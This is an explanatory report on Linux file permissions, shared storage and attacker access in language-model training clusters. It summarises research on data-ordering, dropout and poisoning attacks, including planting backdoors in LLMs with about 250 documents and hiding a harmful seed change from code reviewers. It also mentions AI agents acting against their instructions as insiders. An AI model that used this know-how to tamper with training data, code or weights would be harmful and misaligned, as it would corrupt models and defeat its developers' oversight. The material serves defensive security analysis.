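# Storage access and operating-system controls in machine-learning training clusters

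## How a training cluster stores files and who can reach them

A training cluster is a group of connected computers with AI chips that share storage and train a model together. Large language models are trained on clusters because one computer would take far too long. The shared storage holds almost everything that determines the finished model: the text it learns from, the program that trains it, the copies of the model that the program saves during training, and the final weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Someone who can read these files can steal the model, and permission to change them may also let that person alter how it behaves.

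Dozens or hundreds of people may use one cluster at once. The operating system, usually Linux, keeps their files apart by letting each account access only certain files. Universities and companies ran shared computers this way for decades before anyone trained a language model. Plans for securing AI training often assume that these access controls will stop an intruder who has only an ordinary account.

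### One training run, from login to final weights

*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), published by the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, gives an unusually full account of a large training run. It describes how Apertus, an open language model released in September 2025, was trained on the centre's Alps machine. The largest version has 70 billion parameters and took about three months and more than 6 million GPU hours to train (a GPU is the chip that does most of the arithmetic). *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, divides a supercomputer into four zones, and a run like this one uses all four. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, summarises them as an access zone where users connect, a management zone for administration, a computing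 zone and a data storage zone.

A researcher first connects to a login node, an ordinary Linux server in the access zone, to edit the training program and write a job script. The script is a short text file that specifies the machines needed and the program to start. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (Schuppli, Mujkanovic and colleagues, 2025) includes a job script that specifies 64 compute nodes and then runs train.py. Files like these are usually kept on shared storage so that every node in the job reads the same copy.

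The data has to be in place before the training job starts. For Apertus, a preparation job read compressed text from shared storage, converted it into tokens (integers that stand for words and pieces of words) and wrote them back. The output was about 2,800 files of roughly 22 gigabytes each, 63 terabytes in all. The conversion took only about 60 node-hours, but it loaded the file system heavily enough to disturb other users of the machine.

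The job script then goes to the scheduler. Alps uses Slurm, as many research clusters do. According to SchedMD's *Quick Start User Guide*, Slurm allocates nodes to users for a period, starts and monitors their work there, and manages the queue of waiting jobs. Its central program reads the configuration and writes logs and saved state. A second program, slurmd, runs on every compute node. An older Slurm administrator guide says slurmd must run as root, the administrator account, because it starts jobs on behalf of users. Every compute node therefore runs at least one program that has full rights and acts on messages from the network.

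When the job begins, the compute nodes read a software package (about 20 gigabytes for Apertus), the training program, the data and, if the run is resuming, the latest saved copy of the model. *Anatomy of a Data Pipeline in Deep Learning Training* (Andersen, Shah and colleagues, 2026) traces the path of a single training sample. The sample moves from a disk or across the network into memory managed by the kernel, the core of the operating system. The training program reads it from there, decodes it, groups it with others into a batch and sends the batch to the GPU. Training on text requires little data to be read from disk. A language model with about 3 billion parameters kept a fast GPU busy while reading less than 50 kibibytes a second.

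Nodes often have local disks as well. On the cluster in *Scaling Performance of Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), each node mounts the central file system and also has a 3.8-terabyte local drive. Local space suits files that only one node needs. During the Apertus run, conflicts between thousands of processes using a shared cache of newly compiled GPU programs occasionally crashed the job, so the engineers moved the cache into each node's own memory. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the successor model's training also used node-local storage for compilation caches. Because these caches hold programs that the GPU will run, they deserve the same protection as the source code.

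The nodes periodically write a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the training state. The training state includes running averages for every weight, which make a checkpoint several times larger than the weights alone. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a cluster of 63 nodes, 60 of which were training a model with 102 billion parameters. Each checkpoint was about 1,295 gigabytes, and the nodes wrote one roughly every 2.2 hours during the main phase of training. After a crash, the job reads the last checkpoint and can do so unattended. The Lablup cluster retried failed runs automatically after about ten minutes.

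PyTorch, a widely used training library, saves checkpoints by default in a format called pickle, which can hold arbitrary Python objects. Andersen and colleagues point out that loading such a file can run code that someone has put inside it. The newer safetensors format removes that danger because it holds only arrays of numbers and a short header.

The last checkpoint, or its weights alone, becomes the finished model. According to Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer*, an analysis from IBM's security-testing team, the output of each training run usually goes to artifact storage, and a model registry tracks the versions that may go into production. By that point several copies of the model exist, possibly under different access rules.

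### Who and what can reach the storage

Researchers can train a model from an ordinary user account, as long as it can read the data and write checkpoints somewhere. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), a team trained a small language model on three supercomputers, Snellius, LUMI and Frontier, without administrator rights on any of them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that insiders start with valid credentials and knowledge of the system, so they don't need to break in. Inside an AI company, access rights may differ a lot between employees. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers separately count the people who can query an internal model, fine-tune it, or access its weights.

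Programs that launch jobs, move data or take backups run under service accounts, which can have broader permissions than any researcher's account. Determined AI's launcher, which submits training jobs to Slurm and similar schedulers, uses one such account. According to Determined AI's *HPC Launcher Security Considerations*, this account can transfer ownership of a directory tree to a user before a job and take it back afterwards, and it can submit and control jobs in that user's name. By default this covers every user except root, so an intruder in the account could act as any researcher on the cluster without being an administrator. Service accounts also leave credentials where intruders can find them. Hawkins found that notebooks (the interactive documents in which researchers run code) and the machines that run training jobs often hold credentials for other systems, such as the servers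 that track finished models.

Administrators maintain the nodes and can usually open any file on them. Suppliers may also have access. Five organisations jointly operated the cluster in the Lablup study: SK Telecom ran the cloud, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the scheduling software, NVIDIA the hardware and VAST Data the storage. Not all five could necessarily open the training files, but several of them had to work together to diagnose a fault in the system, and people who diagnose faults tend to need access. On rented equipment there are also other tenants (customers of the same provider), whom the provider has to keep apart.

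Outside software can also reach stored files, because imported code runs with all the rights of the account that starts it. If a researcher can delete a checkpoint, so can every package in the researcher's program. Alps lets its users bring their own software packages, and the Apertus run's training program relied on several layers of libraries and network drivers from different makers. Schuppli and colleagues warn of downloaded models with hidden code in pickle files, and of "dependency confusion", in which an attacker publishes a package under a name that an organisation uses internally, so that the installer fetches the attacker's package. They also report attempts to run a captcha cracker on Alps.

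AI agents are the newest group with access to a cluster's files. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) documents how organisations increasingly give AI models authorised access to networks and other critical resources. An agent that edits code and submits training jobs does so under an account, either a person's or its own. Linux applies the same checks in both cases, because they depend on the account and not on whether a person or an agent is using it.

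### File permissions and the kernel

Every account and every group of accounts on a Linux machine has a number. Every file has one owner and one group. The basic permissions are nine yes-or-no settings that determine whether the owner, members of the group, and everyone else may read, write or execute the file. A file listing shows these settings as nine characters. For example, `rw-r-----` means that the owner may read and write the file, the group may only read it, and everyone else has no access.

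A program must go through the kernel to read a file from disk, and the kernel compares the account running the program with the file's permission settings. The Linux man page *path_resolution(7)* gives the order of the comparison. If the account owns the file, the owner's settings apply. If it doesn't own the file but belongs to the file's group, the group's settings apply. For any other account, the settings in the last three characters of the permission string apply. The kernel uses only one of these sets, so an owner whose settings forbid reading is refused even if the group may read.

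Directories use the same nine settings with slightly different meanings. "Execute" permission on a directory lets an account pass through it. An account needs this permission on every directory along the path to a file, so a closed directory protects everything inside it. "Write" permission on a directory, combined with "execute", normally lets an account add, rename and delete entries. Someone who cannot edit a file may therefore still be able to delete it and put another in its place under the same name.

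The nine permission settings are sometimes too coarse. Access control lists add entries for particular people or groups, for instance to let one outside tester read a file without joining the team that owns it. *Managing file access in a Soperator cluster*, a guide to Slurm clusters from the cloud provider Nebius, explains these lists and recommends a directory layout for training. The root account owns the shared dataset, which everyone may read and only administrators may change. Results go into a separate directory where a whole team can write. Under the usual default that Nebius gives, everyone can read a new file and the owner's group can change it.

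File permissions work across a cluster only if each user and group has the same number on every node. The kernel compares these numbers, not names, so an account numbered 1005 on one machine and 1006 on another could give its user access to a colleague's files. SchedMD's *Quick Start Administrator Guide* lists matching user and group numbers as the first installation step.

On a traditional Unix system, root (user number 0) bypasses every permission check on files. Linux divides root's power into separate capabilities, so a program can be given the one that overrides file permission checks without the others. Administrators normally work under ordinary accounts and use the `sudo` command to run particular commands as root. Privilege escalation means gaining rights that one's account was not given, especially going from ordinary user to root.

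The permission settings are labels stored beside the file and do not encrypt its contents. They protect the file only as long as every request goes through a kernel that checks them correctly, so a flaw in the kernel can make them worthless on that machine.

### The page cache

Reading from disk is slow compared with reading from memory, so the kernel uses spare memory as a page cache, which holds copies of recently read files. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview*, the kernel adds data to the cache whenever a program reads a file, and later reads use that copy. Writes also go to the cache first. The kernel marks the changed pages as "dirty" and copies them to the storage device after a delay, which O'Reilly's *The Page Cache* puts at a few seconds. Programs can ask to bypass the cache, but according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Cache*, normal reads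 and writes go through it.

All programs on a node share these copies, so two researchers reading the same dataset on the same machine get it from the same place in memory.

Training runs vary in how much they depend on the cache. Schuppli and colleagues expected little benefit, because a run generally reads each piece of training data once and in random order. In the Lablup measurements, however, each node loaded about 200 gigabytes of checkpoint and training data into its page cache over some 25 minutes at the start of a session. Reads from the shared storage then fell to almost nothing, and the nodes worked from memory. Some cached data survived from one session to the next. Each node had 2 tebibytes of memory, which probably explains much of the difference.

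In the measured case, the training program read its data from the copy in memory, not directly from the file in storage. The longest session on that cluster ran for more than nine days. If somebody altered a cached page on a node during such a session without changing the stored file, the training program on that node would read the altered version, but an administrator who inspected the file from another machine would find nothing wrong.

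### Containers and virtual machines

Clusters usually run training programs inside containers or virtual machines. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine, with its own directories and processes, but it uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The hypervisor, a layer of software beneath it, separates it from other virtual machines on the same hardware.

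Containers and virtual machines can look alike from inside, but they differ in how much a compromised kernel exposes. A program in a container sends its requests straight to the host's kernel, so a serious flaw in that kernel can expose the host and every other container on it. An attacker who takes over the kernel in a virtual machine controls only that machine, and still has to defeat the hypervisor to reach the others on the same host.

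Training clusters tend to use containers, largely for speed. On Alps, the container software inserts the host's own GPU and network libraries into each container and gives it access to the hardware devices. This leaves much of the host within reach, as the Apertus team learned. Coles and colleagues traced frequent node crashes to a timing error in the Linux kernel that calls to the GPU driver could trigger, and the containers did not prevent this. Kernel developers had fixed the error in 2022, but the newest kernel that the centre had validated for Alps still contained it during training in 2025, so the engineers worked around it by altering the GPU driver. The paper treats the error as a stability problem and does not suggest that anyone could have used it to gain rights.

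### An example cluster

The following example uses an invented cluster with 40 researchers, all in a group called `research`, and three administrators who can become root. One service account, `trainbot`, runs the main training jobs and belongs only to its own group. Everyone can enter the directory `/shared`, but only root can change what is directly inside it. The columns show the permissions, owner, group and name; a leading `d` marks a directory.

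```
drwxr-xr-x  root      root      /shared/data
-rw-r--r--  root      root      /shared/data/tokens.bin
drwxrwxr-x  root      research  /shared/code
-rw-rw-r--  lena      research  /shared/code/train.py
drwxr-x---  trainbot  research  /shared/checkpoints
-rw-r-----  trainbot  research  /shared/checkpoints/step-5000.pt
drwx------  trainbot  trainbot  /shared/final
-rw-------  trainbot  trainbot  /shared/final/weights.safetensors
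```

| File | Who may read it | Who may change it |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens.bin` (training data) | every account | root |
| `train.py` (training program) | every account | all 40 researchers, root |
| `step-5000.pt` (checkpoint) | the researchers, `trainbot`, root | `trainbot`, root |
| `weights.safetensors` (final weights) | `trainbot`, root | `trainbot`, root |

Lena owns `train.py`, but the other 39 researchers can edit it because the group has write permission. Teams often want this for shared code. `trainbot` can read the script but not edit it. Because `trainbot` also runs the script, a researcher who edits it can make `trainbot` write to files that, according to the table, researchers can't write to themselves.

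The checkpoint directory here has stricter permissions than many real ones. Nebius suggests a layout in which a whole team can write to the checkpoint directory, and with the usual defaults, team members can also change one another's files in it. With that layout and those defaults, any of the 40 researchers could alter `step-5000.pt` without exploiting a flaw in Linux or using trickery.

### Three levels of attacker

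The weakest attacker here is the user-level attacker, a person or program that can run code under an account without administrator rights. This could be a disgruntled researcher, an outsider with a researcher's stolen password, a malicious package inside a researcher's program, or an AI agent that works against its instructions.

An attacker with root on one machine can read and alter its local disk, its page cache and the memory of running jobs, and can act as any other account on that machine. In the example, someone with root on a compute node could act as `trainbot` and try to overwrite a checkpoint. Whether the attempt succeeds on shared storage depends on how the storage servers identify users.

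Someone who controls the hardware or the provider can bypass the customer's kernel, which may be working correctly but never receive a request it could deny. A storage supplier's employee who has full control of the storage servers can copy unencrypted files regardless of their permission settings, and control of the hypervisor normally gives access to the memory of the virtual machines it runs.

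File permissions are designed to confine ordinary users, not root or the provider. The assumption to be tested is that an attacker with just an ordinary account can read and change only what the permissions allow. For the example cluster, this would mean that none of the 40 researchers, and nobody who gets into one of their accounts, can alter the training data or the checkpoint, or even open the final weights.

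## Arguments about what operating-system controls can stop

### The case for ordinary controls

An attacker can tamper with a model during training only by changing the data, program, settings or weights that the developer holds. An account without write permission on any of these can't change them while the kernel enforces the permissions. An attacker who becomes root has quicker ways to cause harm than subtle poisoning, such as copying or deleting the weights. On this view, securing a training cluster is the same job as securing any other shared computer.

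Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, come close to this position in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*. "Connectionist AI" refers to neural networks and similar systems that learn from data. They list several attacks on training: adding poisoned data, altering the training settings, editing the weights directly, and retraining a finished model to give it a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). They write that all of these assume "a rather powerful attacker having full access to the developer's IT infrastructure", and that the remedy is traditional IT security. They add that an attacker who can reach the same goal with less effort without touching the AI system will probably do so.

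Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, distinguish between adding poisoned examples to a dataset and changing existing ones. They call changing examples "perhaps less realistic" because the attacker must first break into the defender's database. Adding data requires no break-in, since developers collect much of their material from the public web, where an attacker can publish poisoned examples. If that is the realistic route, developers should spend their remaining effort on checking outside data.

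This argument is good for attackers who start outside the cluster but weaker for a user-level attacker, who already has an account. Neither paper shows that file permissions are enough. Berghoff and colleagues also recommend cryptographic protection of intermediate results, detailed logs of the training process, and checks on the reliability of staff. They want the staff checks because an attacker may be a developer or may work through one, and developers need write permission to do their jobs. ByteDance, for instance, said in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. The argument about attackers' effort can also support the opposite conclusion, because tampering takes little effort if someone with an ordinary account can edit a file that the training job runs.

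Lu and colleagues judge how likely an attack is, not how much control it gives the attacker. An attacker who adds poisoned examples equal to 10% of the original dataset controls one eleventh of the enlarged dataset, or about 9%, while someone who can edit the stored dataset can change all of it. Developers also can't count on finding the damage later, since Berghoff and colleagues consider poisoning very hard to detect after training.

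### Whether reordering data implies changing it

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) reported in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that an attacker could damage a model, or give it a backdoor, by changing only the order of its training examples and not their contents. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard family of training methods, adjusts the model's weights after each small batch of examples. Each adjustment starts from the weights left by the previous batch, so the order affects the result.

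The statistician Andrew Gelman doubted that this made much practical difference. In a blog post, *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), he asked whether anyone who could get in and reorder the data couldn't also change it. He compared this to research misconduct, where it is a short step from picking which data to publish to making up an experiment. He otherwise found the work very interesting. If he is right about access, the controls that protect the data from changes also protect its order, and reordering attacks give defenders little extra to worry about.

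One reader replied in the comments with a passage from the paper in which Shumailov and colleagues list places where an attacker's code could sit: the operating system, the disk, the software that picks random samples, the distributed storage manager, and the part of the training program that fetches data in advance. They write that for large models, "different principals" (different people or organisations) may control these components. That is plausible, since five organisations jointly operated the cluster in the Lablup study.

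Most of the components on that list, however, handle the data itself. A storage server that can return records in the wrong order can usually return false records too, so Gelman's objection holds for it unless the training program checks what it receives. If the program only checks that each record is genuine, it will catch false records but accept genuine ones in a harmful order. It can catch both by checking that each record is the one it requested, for example that the record it receives as number 3 really is number 3.

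The sampling software is a better counterexample, because it determines the order of the data and doesn't need permission to write to the dataset. The same commenter imagined a contributor who proposes a small change to a project's code and says it will make training more reproducible. The change fixes the random seed, the number from which a program calculates its seemingly random choices. Fixing a seed is normal practice, so a reviewer would probably approve the change.

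This answers Gelman, since the contributor affects the order without any access to the data. Likewise, the 40 researchers in the example cluster can edit `train.py` but not `tokens.bin`. But this is still far from a working attack. Shumailov and colleagues trained a second model alongside the first and used its errors to rearrange the data during training. An attacker who can only pick one seed has much less control, and would have to try many seeds and predict what each would do to the model.

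Someone who can edit the training program directly doesn't need the seed, because the program could alter every example after reading it and leave the stored dataset intact. The seed is useful mainly for getting past a human reviewer, who might notice code that alters the data.

Another commenter imagined an attacker who changes the order in which a developer's program collects pages from Wikipedia. The developer could check for missing or extra pages and find nothing wrong. This attacker needs no account on the cluster. But shuffling the pages after collection erases the attacker's order, and training runs generally read data in random order anyway.

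The commenters also disagreed about whether a harmful order could be detected afterwards. The one who proposed the seed change thought this would be almost impossible, even with very detailed logs. Another pointed out that developers routinely watch accuracy from batch to batch and could also compare simple statistics. These checks would probably expose a crude ordering, such as one that puts all the easy examples first, but not a carefully chosen seed. Logs can help more than the first commenter allowed. Berghoff and colleagues recommend recording random seeds, and a developer who has the seed, code and data can often reconstruct the order. However, the log can't show whether the person who chose the seed had tried thousands of others first.

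A further comment suggested drawing the seed from an unpredictable source when the job starts, which would take that choice away. Shumailov and colleagues likewise want developers to be able to show where their randomness came from. But the instruction that draws the seed is in a file, and somebody with permission to edit that file could change the instruction.

### What access control promises

Early work on access control made fairly modest claims about what it could do. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, gives its original purpose as keeping one user's malice or error from harming other users. Lampson describes the rules as a table, the access matrix, with a row for each domain (here, an account) and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell lists what that account may do to that object.

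In the example cluster, the cell for a researcher and `step-5000.pt` contains "read", while the cell for `trainbot` and the same file contains "read", "write" and "owner". An owner can give other accounts rights to the file. Linux stores the matrix by column, as the permission settings on each file. These settings are divided into owner, group and everyone else, a scheme that was already popular when *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) described it.

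The matrix needs a mechanism to enforce it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a running program to use data, devices or other programs. It must be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for experts to establish that it is correct. Anderson was mainly worried about the "malicious user", who has legitimate access to the machine and attacks it from within. He thought it virtually impossible to validate the operating systems of the day, which had 100,000 instructions or more. On a training cluster, the Linux kernel does the reference monitor's job, and it is far larger than those systems.

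Even a perfect reference monitor would only check whether a user has the right to make a request. Anderson required a program to stay within the rights of the user it runs for, and called it "immaterial" whether that user had also written the program. On a training cluster, who wrote the program matters a great deal, because the user whose account runs a job has usually written very little of its code.

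Saltzer and Schroeder warned that anyone who borrows a program has to trust whoever supplied it. They also considered a mathematical routine that several users share. A user who can overwrite it could disrupt everyone else's work, so users should be able to run it but not change it.

Several of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles apply directly to shared code. Least privilege means giving every user and program only the rights needed for the job. Least common mechanism means sharing as little as possible between users, because anything they share may let one of them affect another. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys where feasible, so that one dishonest person can't gain access alone. Saltzer and Schroeder offer these principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and Linux doesn't enforce them. An administrator can give a whole department write access to a program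 that a powerful account runs every night, and the kernel will allow those writes.

Programs with more rights than their users cause a related problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so it had permission to write in its own directory, which also contained the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost the billing information.

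The compiler was the confused deputy because it held some rights of its own and some from the customer, and could not specify to the operating system which to use. `trainbot` could similarly write its log into the file holding the final weights if researchers could choose the log file's name and one of them entered the path of the weights.

Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. (Linux uses the same word for something else, the separate privileges that make up root's power.) The compiler would use its own token to write the statistics and the customer's token to write the debugging output. This works when the program is not malicious. Hardy mentions Trojan horses as a companion problem, in which the program itself is harmful and whoever runs it gives it their access rights. Training jobs that run shared code can be exposed to this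 problem.

### Indirect write access in the example cluster

Suppose the administrators of the example cluster make root the owner of `train.py` and its directory, so that no researcher can edit or replace the script. But the script loads packages from a shared Python environment, a directory of software libraries. Researchers install packages there whenever they need them, so the whole group has write permission. The relevant entries are now:

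```
-rw-r--r--  root      root      /shared/data/tokens.bin
drwxr-xr-x  root      root      /shared/code
-rw-r--r--  root      root      /shared/code/train.py
drwxrwxr-x  root      research  /shared/env
-rw-rw-r--  omar      research  /shared/env/loader.py
-rw-r-----  trainbot  research  /shared/checkpoints/step-5000.pt
-rw-------  trainbot  trainbot  /shared/final/weights.safetensors
```

Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether there is any way a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. To answer, one has to check O'Hara's rights to the file, then whether O'Hara can change those rights, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on.

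Users can also gain access indirectly, through programs that another account runs. Baldwin's *Rule Based Analysis of Computer Security* gives the example of a privileged user who accidentally lets everyone write to the file of commands that their account runs at login. Ordinary users could then gain administrator rights by adding their own commands to that file.

The same reasoning gives a definition of indirect write access. For any file f, let D(f) be the accounts that can change it directly. These are the accounts with write permission, the owner (who can restore a missing permission), and any account that can replace the file through a writable directory. For any job j, let R(j) be all the files that the job reads or executes. The accounts with indirect write access, I(f), are then the smallest set for which:

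```
I(f) = D(f), plus I(g) for every file g in R(j),
       for every job j that runs under an account in D(f)
```

The computation starts with the accounts that can write to each file directly and adds accounts by this rule until nothing changes. Mathematicians call the result a closure. The count excludes root because root can normally change all of these files.

In the example, one job runs as `trainbot`. It reads `tokens.bin` and `step-5000.pt`, and it executes `train.py` and `loader.py`. The set starts with `trainbot`, the only account that can write to the final weights directly. Because the job runs as `trainbot`, everyone who can change any of those four files joins the set. `tokens.bin` and `train.py` add nobody, and `step-5000.pt` adds only `trainbot`, which is already in the set. `loader.py` adds all 40 researchers. Another round adds no one, so the calculation stops.

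| File | Direct write access | With indirect access included |
|---|---|---|
| `tokens.bin` | nobody | nobody |
| `train.py` | nobody | nobody |
| `loader.py` | 40 researchers | 40 researchers |
| `step-5000.pt` | `trainbot` | `trainbot`, 40 researchers |
| `weights.safetensors` | `trainbot` | `trainbot`, 40 researchers |

So 40 people can change the weights, although the permissions on the weights file don't let any of them open it. The kernel enforces every permission correctly. A researcher is allowed to edit `loader.py`, and `trainbot` is allowed to run it and to write to the weights. A reference monitor that met all of Anderson's conditions would allow each step.

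The stored training data is still safe from the researchers. But `loader.py` handles the data on its way to the model, so any researcher could change what the model learns from by altering that file, without touching `tokens.bin`. An altered package could also copy the final weights to a place researchers can read, because `trainbot` has permission to read the weights.

The closure overstates some people's control because it doesn't distinguish reading a file from executing it. Someone who can edit a program gains every right of the account that runs it, while someone who can edit only a text dataset can influence the weights but can't set them to chosen values. A checkpoint in pickle format counts as a program here, since loading it can run code. The closure also leaves out the chance of getting caught. A change to `loader.py` normally takes effect only when a job next loads it, and a colleague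 may notice the change before then.

The result depends heavily on a single directory, the one that holds the environment. If root owned that directory and everything in it, and administrators installed packages on request, only `trainbot` would have indirect write access to the weights, but researchers would have to wait for their packages. Even then, the closure would include only accounts on the cluster. It would leave out the people who write the packages, who don't need an account because their code runs as `trainbot` once an administrator installs it.

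## Experiments on what tampering does to a trained model

Permission to change part of a training run helps an attacker only if the change affects the finished model in a way the attacker wants. Researchers have tested this by sabotaging their own runs, changing the order of the data, the random choices inside the training program, the training text or the saved weights. The researchers assumed the attacker already had the necessary access, so their results show what an attacker can do with that access, not how hard it is to get.

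### Changing only the order of the data

Shumailov and colleagues began the work on data order. All the locations they list for an attacker's code are between the stored dataset and the model, where the code could decide which examples come next without changing any stored file.

The effect follows from the arithmetic of SGD. Let θ be the model's weights and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. For each batch of examples, the gradient g is the direction in which the model's error on that batch grows fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. With two batches:

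```
after batch 1:   θ₂ = θ₁ − η·g₁(θ₁)
after batch 2:   θ₃ = θ₂ − η·g₂(θ₂)
```

The program computes the second gradient at θ₂, where batch 1 has left the weights, and not at θ₁. For a small step, g₂(θ₂) is roughly g₂(θ₁) − η·H₂·g₁, where H₂ (the second derivative) describes how the gradient of batch 2 changes as the weights move. Substituting this gives:

```
θ₃ ≈ θ₁ − η·(g₁ + g₂) + η²·H₂·g₁
```

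Swapping the two batches leaves the middle term unchanged but makes the last term η²·H₁·g₂. Over a whole pass through the data, the last term is η² times the sum of H_j·g_k over every pair in which batch k came before batch j, so an attacker who controls the batch order determines which products are in that sum.

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The error is ½(θ − 1)² on batch 1 and ½(θ + 1)² on batch 2, so at first the two batches push the weight equally hard in opposite directions. If batch 1 comes first, the weight moves to 0.1 and then to −0.01. In the reverse order, it ends at +0.01. In both cases the weight ends slightly on the side favored by the last batch. With random ordering, these small differences tend to cancel out, but an attacker can choose an order that makes them add up. The formula explains why order matters but can't predict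 the damage over a long run, because the terms it leaves out grow with the number of batches.

Finding second derivatives for a large model takes a lot of computation, so Shumailov and colleagues sorted the data by the model's error instead, because examples with large errors usually have large gradients. Their "black-box" attacker can't see the model. It leaves the first epoch (one full pass through the data) unchanged, keeps a copy of the data, and trains a smaller surrogate model on it. From the second epoch on, the attacker ranks the data by the surrogate's errors and delivers it in a harmful order, such as lowest error first.

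*Reordering* changes the sequence of whole batches. *Reshuffling* moves individual examples between batches, so one batch may contain only easy examples and another only hard ones. *Replacement* repeats some examples and leaves others out. The table gives test accuracy, with a range for the four sorting rules the team tried.

| Dataset | Normal training | Reordering | Reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
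| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews (news articles by topic) | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

These figures come from the best epoch of each run. For reshuffling, that was the first epoch, before the attack started. The image models then fell to roughly the level of random guessing, so the 26–31% for CIFAR-10 understates the damage.

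Reordering is much weaker, because averaging over a batch evens out the differences between examples. It had no effect on the news classifier. It also had almost no effect on CIFAR-10 when the program formed new batches every epoch, as training programs commonly do. Accuracy was then 89.4–90.3%. Reshuffling still worked in that case.

The backdoor attack uses replacement. The attacker prepares a batch of images that carry a trigger pattern and a false label, then searches 300 random batches of genuine images for the one with the most similar gradient and feeds the model that batch instead. With a flag-like pattern covering 30% of the image, the CIFAR-10 model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 91% of triggered images when the attacker had access to the model, and for 68% when the attacker had only a surrogate model. Training on altered images achieved over 99%.

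The 91% and 68% are the best results among three batch sizes, and both varied widely with the class the attacker chose. A trigger of nine white lines altered just as much of the image but reached only 34% with model access and 18% without. The figure for an unattacked model was about 11%.

None of these tests involved a large language model, and the method would be hard to apply to one. It spends the first epoch collecting data, but language models are generally trained on each piece of text only once, so nothing would be left to reorder when the attacker was ready. An attacker with an earlier copy of the dataset could rank it in advance, but would need a surrogate good enough to predict the errors of a model that hasn't been trained yet. The backdoor search also has to compute gradients for hundreds of candidate batches, which is far more work than a disk controller could do unnoticed. Of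 the places on the list, the training program itself looks like the most practical.

### Changing the program's other random choices

*Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) gave the attacker control over a different source of randomness. Dropout is a training technique that sets a randomly chosen share of a layer's values, often half, to zero at each step so that the model doesn't depend too heavily on any few of them. The attacker could choose which values to drop but not how many, and could not change the data or the rest of the program. A check of the layer's inputs and outputs would find that they followed the rules of dropout.

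Crude tampering had little effect. When the altered layer always dropped the first half of each batch, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 82.8% to 79.4%. When it instead dropped the largest values, which probably carry most of the information about an image, accuracy fell to 10.5%, about the same as guessing.

A subtler version targets one class. The attacker sets aside 10% of the layer's neurons and lets only a few images, all from the target class, reach them. Those neurons become biased towards that class while the others train normally. When the target was apples in CIFAR-100, the attacked model labelled too many other images as apples, and the share of "apple" predictions that were correct fell from 81.7% to 47.1%. Overall accuracy was 61.2%, slightly above the 60.9% average of normal runs, so checking it alone would not have revealed the attack.

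That was the best result from five attacked runs. Yuan and colleagues justify using the best run by saying that an attacker could repeat the training and pick the best outcome. This is plausible for a dishonest cloud provider, but an intruder in someone else's run would usually get only one attempt.

The researchers also acknowledge that installing the altered layer takes about as much effort as modifying the training library. Someone who can do that has more direct ways to ruin a model. They argue that tampering with dropout is hard to detect and easy to deny, because any particular choice of which units to drop could have occurred by chance.

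### Adding poisoned text

Experiments that add text to the training data come much closer to how companies train language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents an attacker has to plant to give a model a backdoor. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained real text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. A model with a working backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and behaves normally otherwise.

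Poisoning worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not make the poisoning less effective. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Souly and colleagues also resumed training from saved checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, this time to plant a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. About four batches of only poisoned examples were enough, whether they came a quarter of the way through the original run or almost at the end, so someone who controlled the data for only a few steps could plant a backdoor. The backdoor weakened slowly as training continued on clean data.

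Of the experiments in this section, their fine-tuning tests come closest to testing data order on a language model. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and varied the position of the poisoned examples. Spreading them evenly worked best. Putting them all at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 and the learning rate stayed constant, but failed if the learning rate shrank towards the end. Poisoned examples at the start were mostly ineffective because the clean training that followed removed their effect. An attacker who controlled only the order could therefore help or hinder poison that was already in the dataset.

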